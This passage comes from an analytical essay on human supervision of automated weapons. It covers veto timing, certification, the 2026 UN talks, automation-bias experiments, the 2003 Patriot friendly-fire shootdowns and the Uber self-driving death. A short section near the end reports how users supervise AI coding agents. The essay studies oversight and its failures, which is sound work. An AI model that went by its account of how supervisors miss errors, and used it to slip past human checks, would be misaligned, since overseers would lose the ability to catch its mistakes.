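Limits on area and duration are more dependable than human intervention because they need neither fast reactions nor a radio link. Even if HARM and Harpy had the same flawed seeker, HARM would have only a few minutes and a narrow field of view in which to find the wrong radar. Automation can also help before a shot, as in C-RAM, an American system that defends bases against rockets and mortars and automatically creates a no-fire sector around friendly aircraft. A person still authorises each C-RAM engagement,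 so even some very fast defences can keep a human in the loop.

When a remotely supervised weapon loses its link, the intervention window closes completely, so its designers must decide in advance what it will do. Scharre describes three options for uncrewed vehicles:

- A fail-safe vehicle attacks only targets that a person has already authorised.
- A fail-dangerous vehicle may also use limited lethal force to defend itself.
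- A fail-deadly vehicle may go on selecting new targets.

A remote supervisor, unlike a crew on site, cannot physically disable the weapon, and a hack that made it fire wrongly might also block the order to stop.

Holding fire can also get people killed, and more than 30 countries have bought defences with supervised automatic modes to avoid being overwhelmed. Suppose a doubtful track is either a missile that would kill 30 sailors or a friendly jet with two people aboard. If only the number of lives matters, a veto makes sense when the probability that it is the jet is above 30/32, or about 94 per cent. If the track might be an airliner carrying 290 people instead of the jet, the threshold drops to 30/320, or about 9 per cent. The law of war does not weigh sailors against civilians in this way, and a ship may have other defences. But the example shows why a rule such as "when in doubt, stop"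 would work in some waters and be disastrous in others.

### Where control lies if the veto comes too late

According to Scharre, effective control requires the ability to predict what a system will do where it is used and to correct it when it does something else. If correction comes too late, control depends on prediction, and therefore on what people knew and decided before the weapon fired.

One answer is that commanders exercise control when they set a weapon's limits and activate it, as an Aegis captain does. Human Rights Watch (2025), in a statement to a UN expert group, replied that limits lose value the further in advance they are set. Whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians depends on who is nearby and the target's military value at that moment, so the group wants human control at the time of attack. It also said that a kill switch is less meaningful the less time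 the operator has to use it. Setting limits in advance is a small problem for an automatic mode that a crew turns on for a few minutes at sea, but a serious one for a munition that searches for hours over land.

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* (2019), Cummings argues that requiring real-time human control can give false comfort, given how people perform under pressure. She would instead rely on certification, with militaries proving through rigorous testing that a weapon does better than people in similar circumstances.

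The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is a precedent for strict certification. It covers design, materials, construction and testing. According to Scharre, the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, before it introduced the programme, and by 2003 it had lost none certified under it. Scharre doubts that the rest of the military could copy this.

Rare errors are also hard to rule out by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon makes fewer than one mistake in a million encounters, a tester needs about three million encounters without a mistake. No live trial could provide that many, and a simulation contains only the situations its designers thought of. Cummings's standard, which compares the weapon with people, is easier to meet. If people err once in a thousand encounters, about 3,000 trials without a mistake would show that the machine does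 better. This holds only if the trials resemble the war in which the machine will be used, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the trials did not cover.

Campaigners and many governments ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, treats users' understanding of how a system works as a key component of such control. *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), from the British advocacy group Article 36, supported draft UN wording that extended the description of autonomous weapons to include those that need only nominal human input after activation. A veto seems nominal in this sense if it expires before the supervisor has time to think.

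Certification and meaningful control overlap more than Cummings's title implies. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes realistic testing and adequate predictability as essential to meaningful human control. The disagreement is over whether a good enough test record can replace a person's judgment about a particular attack. For incoming missiles over open water it probably can, since that judgment would rarely change the outcome. The case for replacing human judgment is much weaker wherever civilians may be present.

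### The UN talks

Governments have been discussing these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its expert group adopted a report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the text also specifies how people exercise that control and judgment, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparations.

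In den Bosch explained in a session that the United Nations transcribed on 4 September that the adopted report covers weapons by their capabilities, whatever their purpose or primary function. A defence system with a supervised automatic mode would therefore presumably count, even if its crew seldom used that mode. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) records that the draft's paragraph on human judgment and control included the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon. In den Bosch's summary of the adopted report mentions no minimum time for a supervisor to intervene.

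Late changes weakened the text. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, and that the final version omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In den Bosch said that the measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. That requirement may cover some of what was omitted, but the omissions matter here because control depends on predictability when a veto would come too late.

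Before joining the consensus, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. This reading is compatible with on-the-loop supervision, but it would also be compatible with a good deal of unsupervised operation. Russia called human control important for complying with the law but said that states should decide its forms and methods. Austria regretted the deletion of important paragraphs and warned that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle nothing.

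By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, 70 of them parties to the convention. In October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). At the review conference in November, states did not agree to start negotiating a protocol, but the experts will keep drafting until 2028 (日本時事新聞, 2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*). States also left it to the experts to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding. In the meantime, each government decides how much time a supervisor must have.

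## Whether the supervisor notices that the machine is wrong

A supervisor with plenty of time must still notice that something is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking it oneself, can affect even an alert supervisor who is looking at the right screen. Other supervisors stop looking after hours in which nothing happens. Some notice a problem but no longer have the skill to judge it or take over. Because these failures have different causes, a remedy for one may not help with the others.

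### Automation bias in experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target in a simple flight simulator while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

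Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. The aided group also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65 per cent, although the correct readings were on the same screen. On average they thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so blind faith does not explain this.

The aid still improved performance overall, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. That is a good reason to give people such an aid, but not a reason to rely on them as a safeguard, because a veto is useful only when the machine is wrong. A real weapon may be worse in one respect, because an on-the-loop supervisor can let a mistake through by doing nothing, whereas the students had to press a button to follow the aid's mistake.

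Experience with AI affects how much people rely on it, with reliance highest among those with moderate experience. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. After AI advice, people with the least AI background had a 20 per cent chance of switching, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The advice was right or wrong at random, so these figures measure reliance rather than error.

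*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later used the same task in one of the few experiments with a military group. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier rounds, where the right answer was visible, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for background.

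This is encouraging, but the AI's mistakes were easier to notice in the experiment than they are likely to be on a missile watch. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while an air-defence supervisor usually sees the computer's classification first. The AI was also often wrong, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate, as a good air-defence computer is. The experiment could not test whether people miss something the machine fails to report.

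### Long watches and lost skills

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory for help with the vigilance of Patriot crews. According to Hawley, Vane described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained the difficulty two decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The operator also loses skill through lack of practice, and better automation leaves less opportunity to practice. Yet the operator has to take over in unusual situations, and so needs more skill than someone who does the job every day.

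Mary Cummings and colleagues tested the effect of boredom in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). Participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and spent almost half the time distracted. The second-best performer was distracted for almost a third of the session but, by checking back at regular intervals, scored only 1 per cent below the best. Constant attention may therefore be unnecessary where the system signals that it needs a person, but a computer that has mistaken a jet for a missile gives no such signal, or gives the wrong one.

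Patriot crews had lost skills as well. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had left officers less able to keep track of everything else in the air. Automation only partly explains this, since the Army had chosen what to train for.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

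On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The British board of inquiry's report, published by the Ministry of Defence in 2004, found that the battery had queried the jet's identification equipment and received no reply, probably because the equipment had failed. The software's criteria for such missiles were broad enough to fit the Tornado's descent. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had not been trained to recognise false alarms.

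The battery's operating mode is unclear. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic", but it was describing the force as a whole. The British board wrote of a crew who decided to launch, which suggests that people approved the shot. If so, the human was in the loop, and the case shows people accepting a machine's mistake, but it is not direct evidence about on-the-loop supervision.

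After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before each shot, so batteries put their launchers on standby but left their software in automatic mode. This in effect returned the human to the loop, because nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

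The director's order moved the human from in the loop to on the loop, apparently without the director realising it. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The crews could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board concluded that they had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers the board's judgement hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

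The crews had good reason to expect friendly aircraft, since the Defense Science Board counted more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Yet the Army had trained them to trust the software, as a heavy missile attack would require. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that earlier tests had revealed problems with how Patriot classified tracks, but that the crews' training never covered them. The Army's own inquiry criticised "rote drills" and judged the training too limited for such a lethal system.

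A defender of on-the-loop supervision can fairly reply that these crews were badly prepared and that better ones might have caught the errors. Hawley agrees that the crews were badly prepared but doubts that better ones would have caught the errors. He writes that he no longer knows what adequate training for this kind of supervision would mean, and he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to oversee a complex automated system reliably.

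### The Vincennes

The case of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, is a warning against concluding that people should simply trust themselves more. The captain approved the shots, so a human was in the loop. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. This probably overstates what the computer did. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while sailors reported that it was descending and had transmitted a military one. The inquiry blamed stress and said the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected.

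A supervisor in the same state of mind might veto a correct engagement as readily as that crew approved a wrong one.

### When a veto does more good than harm

It matters both when a supervisor misses a wrong engagement and when they veto a correct one. Suppose a ship's automatic defence makes 1,000 engagements, 5 of them wrong. The supervisor catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones but also vetoes 2 per cent of the correct ones. The supervisor then stops 3 errors and blocks about 20 shots that the ship needed.

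Let *e* be the share of engagements that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the supervisor catches, and *f* the share of correct engagements that the supervisor vetoes. If *W* is the harm done by a wrong engagement and *M* the harm done by blocking a needed one, the veto helps on balance when

*e* × *c* × *W* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *M*

With the figures above, a wrong engagement must be about 6.6 times as harmful as a blocked one. Changing one figure at a time gives very different results:

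| Assumption | Errors stopped | Needed shots blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 20 |
| Supervisor catches only 35% of errors | about 2 | 20 |
| Supervisor vetoes only 0.2% of correct shots | 3 | 2 |
| Machine makes 50 errors | 30 | 19 |

The second row uses the rate at which Skitka's students resisted wrong instructions. The last row helps explain why a veto is more useful over a crowded airway, where a machine makes more mistakes, than against ballistic missiles. When the machine makes fewer mistakes, the supervisor has fewer to catch but can still interfere just as often.

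The value of a veto depends as much on how many people each error would kill as on how often errors occur. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a doubtful track, that 30 sailors die each time the supervisor blocks a correct shot. If every wrong engagement would have hit a jet with two people aboard, the supervisor saves 6 lives and loses about 600. If every wrong engagement would have hit an airliner carrying 290, the supervisor saves 870 for the same loss. These totals overstate the deaths caused by vetoes, because a supervisor with time to spare can hold fire, check and then release the shot. They may also overstate the lives saved, because a supervisor who relies on the same faulty track as the computer will tend to make the same errors.

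Research outside the military has had similar findings. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the person and improved it where the AI was not. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and pass uncertain cases to people. A weapon could similarly fire by default on clear missile tracks and wait for approval on doubtful ones. But that works only if the software can identify which of its classifications are doubtful, and in 2003 it presented a track as a ballistic missile when nothing was there.

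### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training about automation bias helps people avoid following an automated aid's wrong instructions. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka explained to one group how people come to rely too much on such aids. This group followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Merely telling students to verify each instruction had no reliable effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen or adding a second crew member. None of these measures reduced the number of events that people missed when the aid failed to report them.

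One remedy is to have crews practise on rare failures, and the Defense Science Board recommended exercises with surprises they had not been briefed on. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and now teaches crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that the courses did not become much longer, that routine postings still move people on before they are proficient, and that crews make similar errors in tests that depart from the script. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that training and procedures are the favoured responses to over-reliance but do not address all its causes.

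Displays could show the machine's level of confidence, though the evidence that this would help is indirect. Kahn and colleagues told participants whether the adviser had finished its testing. Cadets switched answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when it had and 4.6 per cent when it had not, while members of the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. So people with some preparation can adjust their trust to a signal about reliability. The danger is that supervisors may miss errors made with high confidence, because Agarwal and colleagues found that people make less effort when an AI's prediction is confident.

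Bainbridge's half-hour limit implies shorter watches, but a battery or ship needs enough qualified people to rotate, and those coming on watch need time to absorb the situation. Fatigue also comes from work away from the screen. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, notes that operators may already be tired when they begin their visual search, after a long period on the water deploying vehicles.

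Independent identification probably helps the supervisor most, because it provides something to check the machine against. The Tornado's crew died partly because both the software and the people relied on an identification reply that never came. The Defense Science Board found that the identification system had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and that poor links between systems could leave a battery "very much alone". It recommended repairing the identification system, sharing tracks between air defences and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. No experiment shows how many shootdowns these measures would prevent, but a corridor works even when an aircraft's equipment fails and the supervisor is tired.

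### Supervised cars and AI agents

In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator, whose job was to take over if necessary, was looking at a phone until about a second before the crash. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's weak oversight of its operators and its failure to guard against their complacency.

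The car's supervisor had more to look at than someone on a missile watch does, and she still looked away. Her task was arguably harder in one way, because a driver must be ready to steer at any moment, while a weapon's supervisor only has to be ready to stop the weapon.

Users of AI agents, which carry out computer tasks by themselves, often choose to move from in the loop to on the loop. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They therefore seem to be supervising actively, but the interruption rate does not measure how many errors they missed. Most coding mistakes are also reversible,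 so users can still correct them if they notice them late.

### Who takes the blame

Uber's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

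On-the-loop supervision is well suited to producing this result, because a supervisor who could have intervened is easy to identify afterwards. Wilson and colleagues quote the scholar Ben Green's warning that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". The recommended reprimand for the Patriot director fits this description fairly well. The Uber case fits less well, because the operator chose to watch a phone, though that choice was foreseeable.

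The usual reply is that commanders and designers remain answerable whoever is at the console. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case for dropping the loop terms altogether, argues that they draw attention away from earlier human decisions. Shared responsibility answers Elish in principle, because an operator's mistake does not excuse the people who made it likely, but whether those people are held responsible depends on how far back an inquiry goes. General Vane wanted to know how the Army had reached a point at which the shootdowns were almost inevitable. Hawley and his colleagues began their answer with the designers, who automated functions without working out what would be left for people to do. They then turned to the testers, trainers and commanders who left those gaps unfilled, and finally to the operators.
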